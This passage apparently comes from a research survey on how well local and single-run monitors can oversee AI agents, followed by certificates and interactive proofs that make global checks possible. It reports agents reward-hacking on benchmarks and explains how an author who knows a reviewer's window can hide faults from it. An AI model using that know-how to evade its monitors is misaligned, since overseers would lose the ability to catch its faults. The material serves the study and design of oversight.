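where λ measures the component's caution. It approves applicants whose scores reach a threshold. A local monitor checks that applicants with equal scores get equal decisions, and every component passes every time.

Thin-file applicants nevertheless lose more points. If λ = 0.3, two applicants with the same estimate of 0.5 but uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65 would score 0.41 and 0.305. A threshold of 0.4 would admit only the first. Doubling λ would double the gap between their scores.

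De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 components that grew more cautious over time in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. When a monitor tracked the gap itself and restricted components whenever it exceeded 0.05, the gap stayed at 0.052. The simulation shows that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the failure would be at a real bank. The rising caution was built into the model, and the monitor received the exact gap without delay.

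A single decision has no approval rate, and a monitor can learn almost nothing about a group's rate from a pair of decisions. If about half of all applicants succeed, estimating the gap between two groups' approval rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 770 decisions from each group. To be enforceable, a rule also has to limit the gap over a fixed period, such as each quarter. Clarkson and Schneider explain that no finite set of runs can permanently violate a limit on the average response time over all runs, because enough quick responses later would bring the average down. Later approvals could likewise close any gap in approval rates.

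The bank could also prohibit the penalty for uncertainty. Each component could check that rule locally, and the rule would remove this cause of the gap. But the bank would then have to lend as readily on weak evidence as on strong, and might lose more money.

### Blocking more than necessary

A monitor can catch every violation if it may also block compliant behaviour. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. A single-run monitor could stop the calendar leak by blocking every message the assistant sends after reading the reason for any entry. But an assistant that always reads the full calendar first could then never propose a meeting.

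Taint tracking is a milder version of this approach. It labels sensitive data and follows the labels through the program, so it catches a confidential entry that the assistant copies into a message. In the calendar example, the assistant copies nothing, and only its choice of slot depends on the secret. Pandey and colleagues note that tracking such choices too would mean rejecting nearly every disclosure after the agent reads the sensitive data. They also compared six existing guardrails, crediting each with the most its published design could support. The two strongest covered seven of eight classes of violation, but all six missed this kind of leak.

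Ray shows that the information available to a monitor determines the lowest rate of wrongly blocked actions it can achieve for each rate of missed violations. If violating runs look exactly like compliant ones to the monitor, blocking 90% of the violating runs means also blocking 90% of the compliant ones. This is the extreme case of an accuracy bound that Xu (2026) proves for single-run monitors in *The Oversight Gap*.

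An overseer can calibrate a monitor on labelled examples to guarantee a low average miss rate, but Ray warns that the only setting that meets the guarantee may be one that blocks everything. The trade-off also assumes that blocking doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. An agent whose transfer is blocked may try another, so error rates measured without the monitor may not hold once it is in use.

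Preventing the leak can be easier than detecting it. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure only from the information that the agent may use for that purpose. If the calendar tool returned only free and busy times, the choice of slot could not depend on the reasons the user is busy. But the assistant would lose any benefit of knowing those reasons, such as seeing which meetings are easy to move. If the assistant needs the full calendar for other work, it would have to produce the disclosure in a separate run.

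### When a counter or a second run is enough

A monitor needs only a counter when a violation consists entirely of things the agent has already done and the monitor knows in advance what to count. This covers spending caps, limits on total disclosure, and rules such as sending nothing after the user withdraws permission. The monitor can keep its notes short because it knows from the start what to track.

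The counter may need to persist between runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs a different share, no single run reveals the secret, but k runs together do. A monitor would miss this if its counter reset with each run, but would catch it if it kept a permanent record of the shares already released.

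A second run is enough to detect a forbidden dependence if the overseer can change only the forbidden information and the agent otherwise behaves the same way every time. But language models often vary between runs. An assistant that breaks ties at random may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next without leaking anything, so the overseer has to compare how often each answer occurs under each condition. Xu shows that detecting a difference of ε in these frequencies takes on the order of 1/ε² runs per condition, or about 100 for a difference of ten percentage points, ignoring constant factors. Pandey and colleagues add that no finite number of runs can determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether a dependence exists.

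It also matters whether the runs happen in parallel or one after another. Coenen and colleagues note that a monitor can correct every output of parallel runs before releasing any of them, whereas in successive sessions the earlier outputs are final. They prove that no algorithm can enforce every rule of the kind they study across successive sessions, but they give a method for safety properties. In the calendar example, a monitor could record which slot the assistant offered for each combination of request and free times, and substitute the same slot whenever that combination recurred. The recorded runs would then satisfy the purpose rule, but the first offer might still have depended on a hidden reason, so this would enforce consistency without ruling out every leak.

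Finally, the overseer has to decide which differences between runs count. Comparing everything in two responses is too strict, and in Xu's tests it flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. Pandey and colleagues had a related problem when auditing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling episodes that kept the free times the same but varied the hidden reason. Their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they inspected the result, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions and the analysis had picked up an irrelevant difference in wording.

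The corrected audit found no leaks, so the leak rate on this task is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. The model also refused all ten injected instructions to forward information to an unintended recipient and stayed within the permitted scope in all ten sharing tasks, but ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%. In all three tests, safety came from the model's own behaviour, not from a monitor, so a different model would need a new audit.

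## Do real faults hide from small windows, or only worst-case ones?

In the 1,000-step circular argument, every step has the same form and cites only other steps in the circle, and the wording doesn't reveal a step's position. Real work is rarely so uniform. A long argument cites sources, repeats its main claims and refers back to earlier sections, so a mistake in one place often leaves signs in others. The limits on local views are worst-case results, and they don't measure how common faults like the circle are. If most real faults leave a trace in some small window, an overseer could largely ignore the theorems.

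The proofs also require a reviewer to accept every good instance, however odd. Suppose that in typical sound arguments one step in ten cites an outside source, while the circular argument cites none. A reviewer who reads a single 21-step excerpt and objects if it has no citations will always catch the circular argument, and will wrongly object to a typical sound argument only about 11% of the time (0.9²¹). The theorem still holds, because every excerpt of the circular argument could occur in some sound argument. But such excerpts are rare in typical sound arguments, so a reviewer who tolerates some false alarms can use them to detect the circularity.

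### How much a window can reveal

Let P₀(A) be the probability that good work produces a window in some set A, and P₁(A) the same probability for bad work. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P₀(A) and P₁(A) for any set A. It is 0 if good and bad work produce the same windows equally often, and 1 if no window could come from both. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good work it approves and the share of bad work it blocks, so guessing scores 50%. Xu uses the bound

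balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of windows the monitor approves. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the last bracket can't exceed TV. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the windows that are more likely to come from good work than from bad. Xu applies this classical result to monitors that see one run. The proof doesn't depend on what a window contains, so the bound also covers a reviewer who reads an excerpt. If the circle and the sound arguments differ only in their citations, TV is 0.89 and the limit is about 95%.

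In Xu's main example, a service answers customers' questions about their own records, and the fault is revealing another customer's data. The monitor sees one question and one answer. If a customer asks for a delivery address and a leak gives someone else's equally plausible address, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat 50%. If half the leaks give a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type, TV is 0.5. A monitor that blocks only those answers catches half the leaks and raises no false alarms, so it scores 75%, the highest possible score in this case. If every leak gives the wrong kind of value, TV is 1 and the same monitor scores 100%.

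### What monitors do with the evidence

Xu tested nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal record. Each kind had four interchangeable values, and a coin toss decided which of two values belonged to the customer, so TV was known exactly. At TV = 0 all nine models scored at chance, which is the best possible result. At TV = 1 they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the answer was on the list of values for that kind of record.

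Xu removed most of this shortfall in seven of the models by telling them to check whether the answer was the right kind of value, which raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points. At TV = 0 the same instruction made no real difference, as the bound requires. These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the size of the shortfall may be out of date, but the limit at TV = 0 applies to any model.

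The bound shows how much of a monitor's shortfall is unavoidable. If TV is 0.5 and a monitor scores 60%, it falls 40 points short of perfection. No monitor could recover 25 of those points, but a better one could recover the other 15. Xu divides the recoverable part into knowledge that the monitor lacked and evidence that it failed to use. In a control test, every leak showed one particular value from the correct list. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which value to look for could benefit. The models scored 49.8%, and better instructions to examine the answer would not have helped because they lacked that knowledge.

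Leaks at TV = 0 violate a hyperproperty, so the monitor needs a second run in which the service handles the same request but another customer's data is different. The table gives the average balanced accuracy that Xu measured with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two runs.

| What the monitor had | No rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
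| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help because the models lacked the information to predict its contents. Their predicted answer matched the real one 1.2% of the time, and they usually repeated the answer they already had. Executing the run supplied the missing information, but most of the gain appeared only when the models also had the rule.

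The method doesn't transfer reliably to other faults. Xu repeated the test for sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the opinion of the person asking. The average score with two runs and a rule was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, stayed at 50%.

An overseer also cannot rely on the monitor to report that its window is too small. Xu let the models answer that they could not verify a case, but they gave that answer in only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to decide. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean answers.

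An earlier version of the benchmark gives the objection some support. Xu first wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two language models judged all 40 impossible to decide from a single answer. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that had an order, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the records. Xu left this pattern even while trying to write invisible faults, and needed a random procedure to remove it.

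### How widely the evidence is spread

Nobody knows the TV of real work, but researchers can examine where the evidence of a fault lies. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents small prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the score on public test data but fail on fresh data. In one task, an agent could look up a customer's past results instead of learning to predict new ones. Taking such a shortcut is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

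Two language models judged the records of 1,258 runs, and both found reward hacking in 681. The steps they cited as evidence covered a median of 31% of the run. In a third of the tasks, coin tosses had determined the labels, so there was nothing to learn. An agent could beat 50% on these tasks only by fitting the public labels, for instance by trying many predictions and keeping the ones that scored well. Each attempt can look like an ordinary experiment. In the 41 such cases, the cited steps covered a median of 52% of the run, and the evidence was in the record of the run, not in the submitted code.

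The code was more revealing in other tasks. In 409 of the 681 cases, at least one judge found the exploit directly visible in the submitted program, and the judges cited a median of 8.7% of its lines. A reviewer with a small window could plausibly catch many of these exploits if the window covered the right part of the program.

Prasad and colleagues caution that their figures measure where the judges cited evidence, not how likely a monitor is to notice it. Widely spread evidence could make detection easier. If any one of the cited steps would arouse suspicion, ten random steps from a run in which 31% of steps are cited would include at least one about 98% of the time. But if the steps are suspicious only in combination, the monitor may need to see many of them at once. The study doesn't show which situation is more common.

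An overseer who can score a run on fresh data may not need to read the run at all. On tasks scored by accuracy, hacked runs did a median of 25 percentage points worse on fresh data than on public data, compared with half a point for the other runs.

### Functions and repositories

For software, a natural small window is a single function. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable, and confirmed that 151 were. None of the 151 could be identified with certainty from its own code. For example, one function divides by a number that its caller supplies, and crashes if that number is zero. This can happen only if some caller can pass zero. In nearly all cases, the missing information was either what callers pass to the function or what other functions do when it calls them.

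They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a program for each in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. A cautious reviewer who flagged every function that would be vulnerable in some program would therefore flag 91% of these functions. The sample is mostly C code, so results for other languages may differ.

Yet automated detectors that see only one function often score well on these datasets. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. On one dataset it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On another it scored 11%, against 48%. Vulnerable and secure functions can therefore differ on average in the words they contain, even when a function's own code doesn't settle whether it is vulnerable. These differences may disappear when the functions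 being compared are more alike. Risse and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading detectors did barely better than chance at telling a faulty function from its repaired version.

The missing evidence is often only a few steps away. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced real flaws from the point where an outsider can reach the program to the unsafe operation. Of the 380 traces they grouped by length, 278 had at most seven steps, each a specific place in the code. Seven places fit easily into a window of 21 pieces, but the reader has to know which seven to include. The best agent located 7 of the 31 flaws with nine or more steps, even though it had a published description of each flaw. When agents were also given both ends of a trace, they recovered only 31% to 54% of the steps in between. The tests used open-weight models, which are weaker than the strongest models.

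Some flaws are visible only when code is compared with the rest of its project. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines, that changes how long the program waits for a reply. Every line is correct, but the function lacks a check that similar functions in the project use to turn away users with read-only access.

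Their system gives a model each promising function together with the functions it calls, relevant definitions and a short summary of the project's users, resources and security boundaries. In the LOCAL model, this is roughly a radius-1 view plus a little information about the whole. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 of 35 known flaws. Among the first 18 repositories in the results, it found ten flaws in at least one of three attempts, while the same model found five when it was given each function alone. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, allowed to explore each repository freely, also found five, though with far fewer false alarms.

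More context doesn't always help. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding information about callers and callees didn't help strong code models unless they also had a structured way to reason about it, much as Xu's monitors needed both a second run and a rule. *DREA* (2026) attributes most of its improvement to a planning agent that forms a hypothesis about a flaw and then chooses which code to read, instead of being given a fixed amount of context in advance. These results suggest that real software flaws usually depend on things outside a single function, but that a small, well-chosen window is often large enough to hold them.

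### Do longer context windows solve the problem?

A window that holds the entire work removes the limit on distance, and some models now accept a million tokens or more. But a model doesn't necessarily use everything it can take in. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the models' overall scores by an average of 24%, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Part of the loss occurred because some windows were too small, and the benchmark cuts out the middle of any text that a model can't hold.

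Scores fell most on finding specific passages and answering questions about documents, and less on understanding code. For example, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. Poor retrieval matters for oversight because a reviewer looking for a contradiction has to retrieve both conflicting statements.

Accuracy can fall even at moderate lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, although one model lost nothing. This can also happen when a model's output is simple. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model called Jev, which returns only a decision, fell from 93.5% accuracy on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and two ordinary language models used evidence least when it was near the middle of the text.

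The difficulty of the question matters as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens. Leading models did well on many of the easier versions, but their performance collapsed as the questions became harder.

These weaknesses are shrinking quickly. Huang and colleagues report that the loss from extending the range to a million tokens was 26% for Claude Opus 4.5 but 8.5% for its successor, and 21% for GPT-5.2 but 9% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have since appeared. The limits on local views may soon matter little in practice for work that fits in one window, but they will still matter when the work doesn't fit or reading everything costs too much.

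A longer window also can't show a monitor a run that never happened. Xu lengthened the records from 2 turns to 64, and monitors that saw one run stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. When monitors saw two runs and a rule, five of seven models held steady or improved as the records grew, but the other two lost up to 39 points.

### When the author knows the window

All these measurements are of faults that nobody was trying to hide from a particular reviewer. An author who knows what the reviewer sees can choose bad work that looks like good work in that window. The relevant TV is then the smallest the author can achieve while keeping the fault, which may be far below the average for ordinary faults.

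In the circular argument, the author could add an irrelevant citation to one step in ten. If the reviewer can't tell that these citations support nothing, the only remaining clue is that a sound chain has two ends. An excerpt centred on a random step reaches one of the ends about 2% of the time. TV therefore falls from 0.89 to about 0.02, and the best possible balanced accuracy falls from 95% to 51%, which is close to the worst case.

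Keeping the window's position secret helps expose some faults, but it can't expose the circle. Suppose a fault lies between two neighbouring steps and the overseer cuts the work into separate chunks of 21 steps. An author who knows the cuts can always place the fault across one of them. If the overseer chooses the starting point at random after receiving the work, a cut separates those two steps only about one time in 21.

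Some traces of a fault are harder to remove than others because the fault itself produces them. An author can change the words in a vulnerable function without repairing it, so a detector that relies on word counts is easy to fool. But an agent that fits coin-toss labels in the public data can't make its predictions succeed on fresh coin tosses, however innocent its code looks. An overseer who expects an adversary should give more weight to evidence like these failed predictions than to word counts.

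A training process can act as the adversary without any planning. If a developer trains an AI system repeatedly and keeps the versions whose work passes a monitor, the process may favour faults that leave no trace in the monitor's window. The developer would then have to measure the monitor's accuracy again on the new system's work, using a check that the training didn't reward the system for passing.

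## Can added labels make a global property checkable piece by piece?

Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000-step circular argument ask its author to number the steps. Each reviewer reads one step together with the steps it cites, and objects unless every cited step has a lower number. An author whose argument is sound can always satisfy this rule by numbering the steps in order from the premises to the conclusion.

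No numbering can make the circle pass. The step with the lowest number cites another step in the circle, whose number can't be lower, so a reviewer objects. If the author numbers the steps in order, the objection comes at step 1, which cites step 1,000. Starting the numbers elsewhere only moves the objection to a different step.

The numbers therefore work even if the author is trying to deceive the reviewers. Each number takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so numbering the whole argument takes only 10,000 bits. With the numbers, a reviewer needs to see only two steps at a time instead of 999.

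The same rule works for arguments that branch. A reader who goes through such an argument once may need about a million bits of notes if its 1,000 steps are densely linked. The author can also number each step by the length of the longest chain of citations beneath it. If no chain has more than 31 links, 5 bits per step are enough.

Applying this to real reviewers requires two assumptions. First, every reviewer must see the same number on the same step. Otherwise, an author who prepares a separate excerpt for each reviewer could number the last step 1,000 in one excerpt and 0 in another, and the circular reasoning would pass. Second, each step must cite everything it relies on, because reviewers can't use the numbers to detect a dependency that nobody recorded.

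### Labels from an untrusted prover

The numbers are an example of a certificate, a set of extra labels, written by an untrusted prover, that lets local checks establish a global property. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) traces the idea to research on networks that repair themselves after faults. When the nodes of such a network build a spanning tree, each also stores its distance from the root, so that the nodes can later detect whether the tree has been corrupted.

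Korman, Kutten and Peleg separated the checking from the building and called the result a proof-labelling scheme. It has two parts: a method for assigning labels, which may use knowledge of the whole network, and a local check that every node runs. For a set L of good instances, a graph G with inputs x, and a labelling ℓ, the scheme must satisfy

(G, x) ∈ L ⇔ there is some ℓ for which every node accepts.

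Completeness means that every good instance has a labelling that all nodes accept. Soundness means that in a bad instance at least one node rejects, whatever labels the prover writes. The size of a certificate is the number of bits in its longest label.

In a proof-labelling scheme, a node sees its own name, input and label, but only the labels of its neighbours. *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing* (Göös and Suomela, 2016) lets each node see everything within a fixed radius, which can reduce the need for labels. For example, nodes in this model can check that all inputs are the same by comparing theirs with their neighbours', whereas nodes in a proof-labelling scheme need labels that repeat the inputs. Neither model limits how much a node can compute.

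The standard scheme for spanning trees shows how labels can rule out several faults at once. The prover chooses a root and gives every node the root's name and the node's distance from the root along the chosen links. The nodes then apply these rules:

- Neighbours must have the same root name.
- A node at distance 0 must be the named root, and its chosen links must all lead to nodes at distance 1.
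- A node at any other distance d must have exactly one chosen link to a node at distance d − 1, and its other chosen links must lead to nodes at distance d + 1.

If the chosen links contain a cycle, a node with the largest distance on the cycle has two neighbours there with distances no larger than its own. The rules allow at most one, so the node rejects. If the links form several separate trees, each tree must contain a node at distance 0. If every node gives the same root name, only one of these distance-0 nodes can have that name, so another rejects. If the root name differs somewhere, two neighbours give different names and reject.

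In a plan of 1,000 tasks, labels of about 20 bits per task would let reviewers confirm that every task traces back to one original request. Without labels, the radius they would need to examine around each task would be proportional to the size of the plan.

### What short labels can establish

A spanning tree also lets the nodes count how many of them are marked. The prover gives each node the number of marked nodes in its branch of the tree, including the node itself. Each node checks that its number equals the sum of its children's numbers, plus one if the node itself is marked. The root then has the total for the whole network. An AI agent could attach running totals to its record in the same way, so reviewers who each see two consecutive actions could together confirm how much it spent.

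Some certificates need only one bit per node. Göös and Suomela describe one that proves there is no route from a node s to a node t, even if links can be followed in only one direction. The prover marks every node that s can reach. The nodes check that s has a mark, that t does not, and that no link leads from a marked node to an unmarked one. In a program, such marks could show that text from an untrusted web page never reaches the module that makes payments, if the links include every way data can flow. Proving that a route exists is harder when links have a direction, and Göös and Suomela leave open whether labels of constant size are always enough.

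Labels of one bit each can even prove that a solution is the best possible. Suppose an AI system assigns workers to tasks, at most one task per worker and one worker per task, and reports that no other assignment would fill more tasks. It can prove this by marking either the worker or the task in each assigned pair, so that every worker and task that could be paired have at least one mark between them. Each pair in any other assignment would then need a different mark, so no assignment can have more pairs than there are marks, which is the number of pairs the system assigned. König's theorem guarantees that suitable marks exist whenever the assignment is the best possible.

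The table gives certificate sizes from Feuilloley and from Göös and Suomela. The figures for 1,000 pieces mostly ignore constant factors.

| What the labels prove | Bits per piece | For 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The given colours differ between neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Some colouring with three colours exists | 2 | 2 |
| No route leads from s to t | 1 | 1 |
| The chosen links form a spanning tree | About log n | 10 |
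| The chosen links form the cheapest spanning tree | About log² n | 100 |
| No colouring with three colours exists | At least about n²/log n | 100,000 |
| The network is symmetric | About n² | 1,000,000 |

To prove that a spanning tree has the lowest total weight, the prover records how an algorithm would have built it. At the start, every node is a separate fragment. In each round, every fragment joins another through its lowest-weight outgoing link, so the number of fragments at least halves, and 1,000 nodes need at most 10 rounds. Each label describes the node's fragment in every round, which takes about log n bits per round if the weights are not extremely large.

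### Why some labels have to be long

Short labels eventually repeat, and a dishonest author can exploit the repetition. With 8-bit labels, a sound chain of 1,000 steps has only 256 possible labels, so some steps must share one. Suppose steps 200 and 700 do. If the author makes step 201 rest on step 700 instead of step 200, steps 201 to 700 form a circle, but a reviewer who sees only the label of the cited step notices no change. In general, the labels for a chain of n steps need on the order of log n bits. Feuilloley describes a more elaborate version of this argument that also covers reviewers who see names and everything else within a fixed radius.

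Checking symmetry requires far longer labels. A network is symmetric if one can rearrange its nodes, moving at least one, and keep exactly the same links. Göös and Suomela consider a network made of two parts of k nodes each, joined by a path of k more. Neither part is symmetric on its own, so the whole network is symmetric exactly when both parts have the same structure. The nodes on the path must compare the two parts using only the labels.

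For k = 100, there are about 2⁴⁴²⁵ possible structures for each part. If nodes see one link away and the labels on three consecutive nodes of the path contain fewer than 4,425 bits in total, then two different structures, A and B, must lead to the same three labels. We can then join the left half of the network with A at both ends to the right half of the network with B at both ends, overlapping them at those three nodes. The new network has A at one end and B at the other, but every node sees exactly what it would see in one of the two symmetric networks, so every node wrongly accepts. At least one of the three labels must therefore have about 1,475 bits. The number of possible structures grows so fast that the required label size is proportional to n².

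Proving that no three-colouring exists is hard for a similar reason. Göös and Suomela build a network from two halves, each of which encodes a long list. The network has a three-colouring exactly when some entry appears in both lists. Only about log n paths connect the halves, and the labels on them need on the order of n² bits to prove that the lists share no entry. Proving that they do share one is easier because the labels only have to identify it, just as they can simply give a colouring when one exists.

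No property of a connected network of n nodes needs labels longer than about n² bits, not counting any inputs to the nodes, because the prover can give every node a map of the entire network. Each node checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings, then decides the question alone. Putting the whole map in each label may defeat the purpose of labels for an overseer with bounded context. But if each piece depends on only a few others, a reader could easily hold a list of all the links, though not the text of all the pieces, and could use it to settle any question that depends only on the links.

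Accepting a less exact answer can also shorten the labels. The diameter of a network is the greatest distance between any two nodes. Feuilloley reports that proving the diameter is at most k requires labels of at least about n/k bits. If the overseer accepts a bound of 2k, the prover can choose one node and label every other node with its distance from that node. If none of these distances exceeds k, no two nodes are more than 2k apart, and the labels take only about log n bits.

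### Which sizes occur, and what happens when labels contain mistakes

Ardévol Martínez, Caoduro and colleagues (2022), in *Lower bound for constant-size local certification*, observe that the natural properties studied so far need labels of constant size, of roughly log n bits or a small power of log n, or of a size polynomial in n. The exact constants are hard to determine. They prove that, for any k ≥ 3, one bit per node can't certify that a graph is k-colourable when nodes see only their neighbours' labels. It remains open whether about log k bits are always necessary.

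*Complexity landscape for local certification* (Bousquet, Feuilloley and Zeitoun, 2025) shows that in general networks with named nodes, for every label size from log n to n², some property needs labels of that size. But on a ring of unnamed nodes, no property needs labels that grow with n but stay well below log n. On a path, this gap ends at log log n. To prove that a path does not have a particular length, the prover can pick a small divisor that gives that length and the actual length different remainders, then number the nodes in a repeating cycle up to that divisor. Writing down the divisor can take as few as log log n bits.

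These savings matter little for oversight, because 10 or 20 bits per piece is already almost nothing. The difference that matters in practice is between labels that fit easily beside each piece and labels nearly as large as the whole work.

Wider windows can shorten labels too, because the prover can spread one number over several neighbouring pieces. Feuilloley reports that nodes that see about log n links away can check a spanning tree with constant-size labels. Ardévol Martínez and colleagues describe an open conjecture that seeing t times as far always allows labels about t times shorter.

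An honest author can make mistakes in the labels, and under the ordinary rules one mistake can cause a sound argument to be rejected. *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary alter up to i labels within 2i + 1 links of each node. Each node reads the labels within 2i + 1 links and accepts if there is a way to change at most i of them so that all the nodes within 2i links would accept.

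Checking can provably tolerate some wrong labels for three properties: having a cycle, having no cycle and being bipartite. An instance without the property still fails whatever its labels, so this tolerance doesn't help a dishonest prover. On a chain, a checker with a window of 21 steps could tolerate up to four wrong labels in any neighbourhood of that size. Tolerating i wrong labels requires a view of more than i links, however long the labels are.

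### Random checks after the labels are fixed

So far, the nodes have checked their labels without randomness. Fraigniaud and colleagues study what randomness adds to nondeterministic local decision, a model in which the labels must work whatever names the nodes have. Distances from a root still prove that a network is a tree, but no labels can prove that every node's input equals the number of nodes in the network. Suppose a ring of 21 nodes has the input 21 everywhere, along with labels that all its nodes accept. A ring of 42 nodes can carry two copies of the same sequence of inputs and labels. Nodes that see up to 10 links away would accept this ring too, although its inputs are wrong.

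A map and a random check overcome this obstacle. The prover gives every node a map of the network and the node's position on it, and neighbours compare their maps and positions. A false map can pass this comparison only if the real network repeats it several times, as the larger ring does, and then at least two nodes have position 1. The nodes can look for a second position 1 with the coin-tossing rule they used to look for a second leader. They can then decide every property that a computer can decide, but no more reliably than that rule, which is right about 62% of the time if it is equally reliable on good and bad networks. The pieces of reviewed work usually have unique names, such as file paths, so the prover could instead name the piece at position 1.

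Randomness helps much more if the prover must commit itself before the questions it has to answer are chosen. *Interactive Distributed Proofs* (Kol, Oshman and Saxena, 2018) uses this to reduce the labels needed to check symmetry from about n² bits to about log n bits.

In their protocol, the prover first tells each node where the claimed rearrangement would move it. The nodes then choose a random seed, which determines how to compute a short fingerprint of the network's table of links. If the rearrangement changed any link, the original and rearranged tables would probably have different fingerprints. The fingerprint of the whole table is a sum of contributions from individual nodes, so the prover can supply partial sums along a spanning tree for the nodes to check, much as they check a count.

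The order of the messages is essential because a prover that knew the seed in advance could search for a false rearrangement whose fingerprint matched. The guarantee is also probabilistic. Kol and colleagues require good networks to pass with probability at least 2/3 and bad ones to pass with probability at most 1/3.

*The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (Naor, Parter and Yogev, 2018) generalises this approach. If a program that sees the entire network can check a property in time proportional to n, the prover can convince the nodes that the property holds in three messages, with labels of about log n bits. The paper also shows that interaction reduces the labels for proving that there is exactly one leader to a constant size, while any certificate without interaction needs about log n bits.

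About log n bits are enough to check planarity without interaction. *Distributed Interactive Proofs for Planarity with Log-Star Communication* (Gil and Parter, 2025) uses interaction to reduce this to the order of log* n, and log* n is at most 5 for any network that could exist.

Interaction can't shorten every certificate. In *Trade-offs in Distributed Interactive Proofs*, Crescenzi, Fraigniaud and Paz (2019) construct a property with certificates of about n bits and prove that no fixed number of exchanges with the prover can make the labels substantially shorter.

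An overseer could use such a protocol by freezing an AI system's work and labels, drawing a random seed, and asking the system to respond. For cases where the system can no longer answer questions, Naor and colleagues suggest computing the challenges from the labels with a hash function, which turns any text into a short, unpredictable string. False labels that pass would then exist, but finding them would take more computation than the system is assumed to have. The guarantee would no longer hold against a system with unlimited computing power, so the overseer would have to judge how much an advanced AI system could compute.

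### Proofs that need only a few random reads

All these methods require someone to check every piece. In a circle of steps numbered from 1 to 1,000, only the reviewer of step 1 has grounds to object, so a spot check of 21 random steps would find the fault about 2% of the time. The labels guarantee a contradiction somewhere, but a dishonest author can confine it to one place.

Probabilistically checkable proofs remove that option by encoding the proof so that any fault affects much of the text. For example, the prover can treat 1,000 numbers as points on the graph of a polynomial of degree at most 999, using arithmetic modulo a prime just above a million, and then write out the polynomial's value at every point, about a million values. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 999 points. Changing even one of the original numbers therefore changes at least 99.9% of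 the encoded text, so checking one value at random would almost certainly find a difference.

The reader has no correct copy to compare with, so a complete construction needs further tests. Some check that the text comes from such a polynomial, and others check that the encoded proof obeys the rules of inference. Each test reads only a few places. According to the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, a prover can rewrite any formal proof in this way with at most a polynomial increase in length. A reader who looks at a fixed number of randomly chosen bits always accepts a correct proof. If the statement is false, the reader rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover wrote. With ten independent checks, the reader accepts a false statement with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

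The theorem greatly reduces how much of the proof a checker must read, but not how much of the statement. To check the statement "this program never deletes a backup", the checker must know which program it concerns, and so may have to read all the code. The prover would have to encode the program as well, and the checker would need some assurance that the encoded program is the one that will run. The prover also has to fix the entire text before it learns which places the checker will read.

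### Proofs for a reader with little memory

A reader who carries notes from chunk to chunk is limited instead by the size of those notes. If the first chunk contains the answers to K yes-or-no questions and a later chunk determines which answer is needed, the notes need K bits. In a streaming interactive proof, the reader goes through the data once and then gets help from an untrusted prover that kept a copy.

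Suppose the answers are a₁, …, a_K, each 0 or 1. Before starting, the reader picks a secret random number r below some large prime q. While reading, it computes

F = a₁ + a₂r + a₃r² + … + a_K r^(K−1), modulo q.

When the reader later needs one of the answers, the prover sends the whole list again. The reader recomputes F as the list arrives, notes the answer it needs, and trusts that answer only if the new F matches the old one. A false list gives the same F for at most K − 1 values of r, so with 1,000 answers and a prime near one billion, it passes with probability less than one in a million. The reader has to keep only r and F between the two readings, about 60 bits instead of 1,000.

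The reader can also keep separate totals for smaller blocks. With a million answers in 1,000 blocks, the totals take about 30,000 bits, but the prover has to resend only the 1,000 answers in the relevant block. Protocols with more rounds can reduce both the notes and the messages much further.

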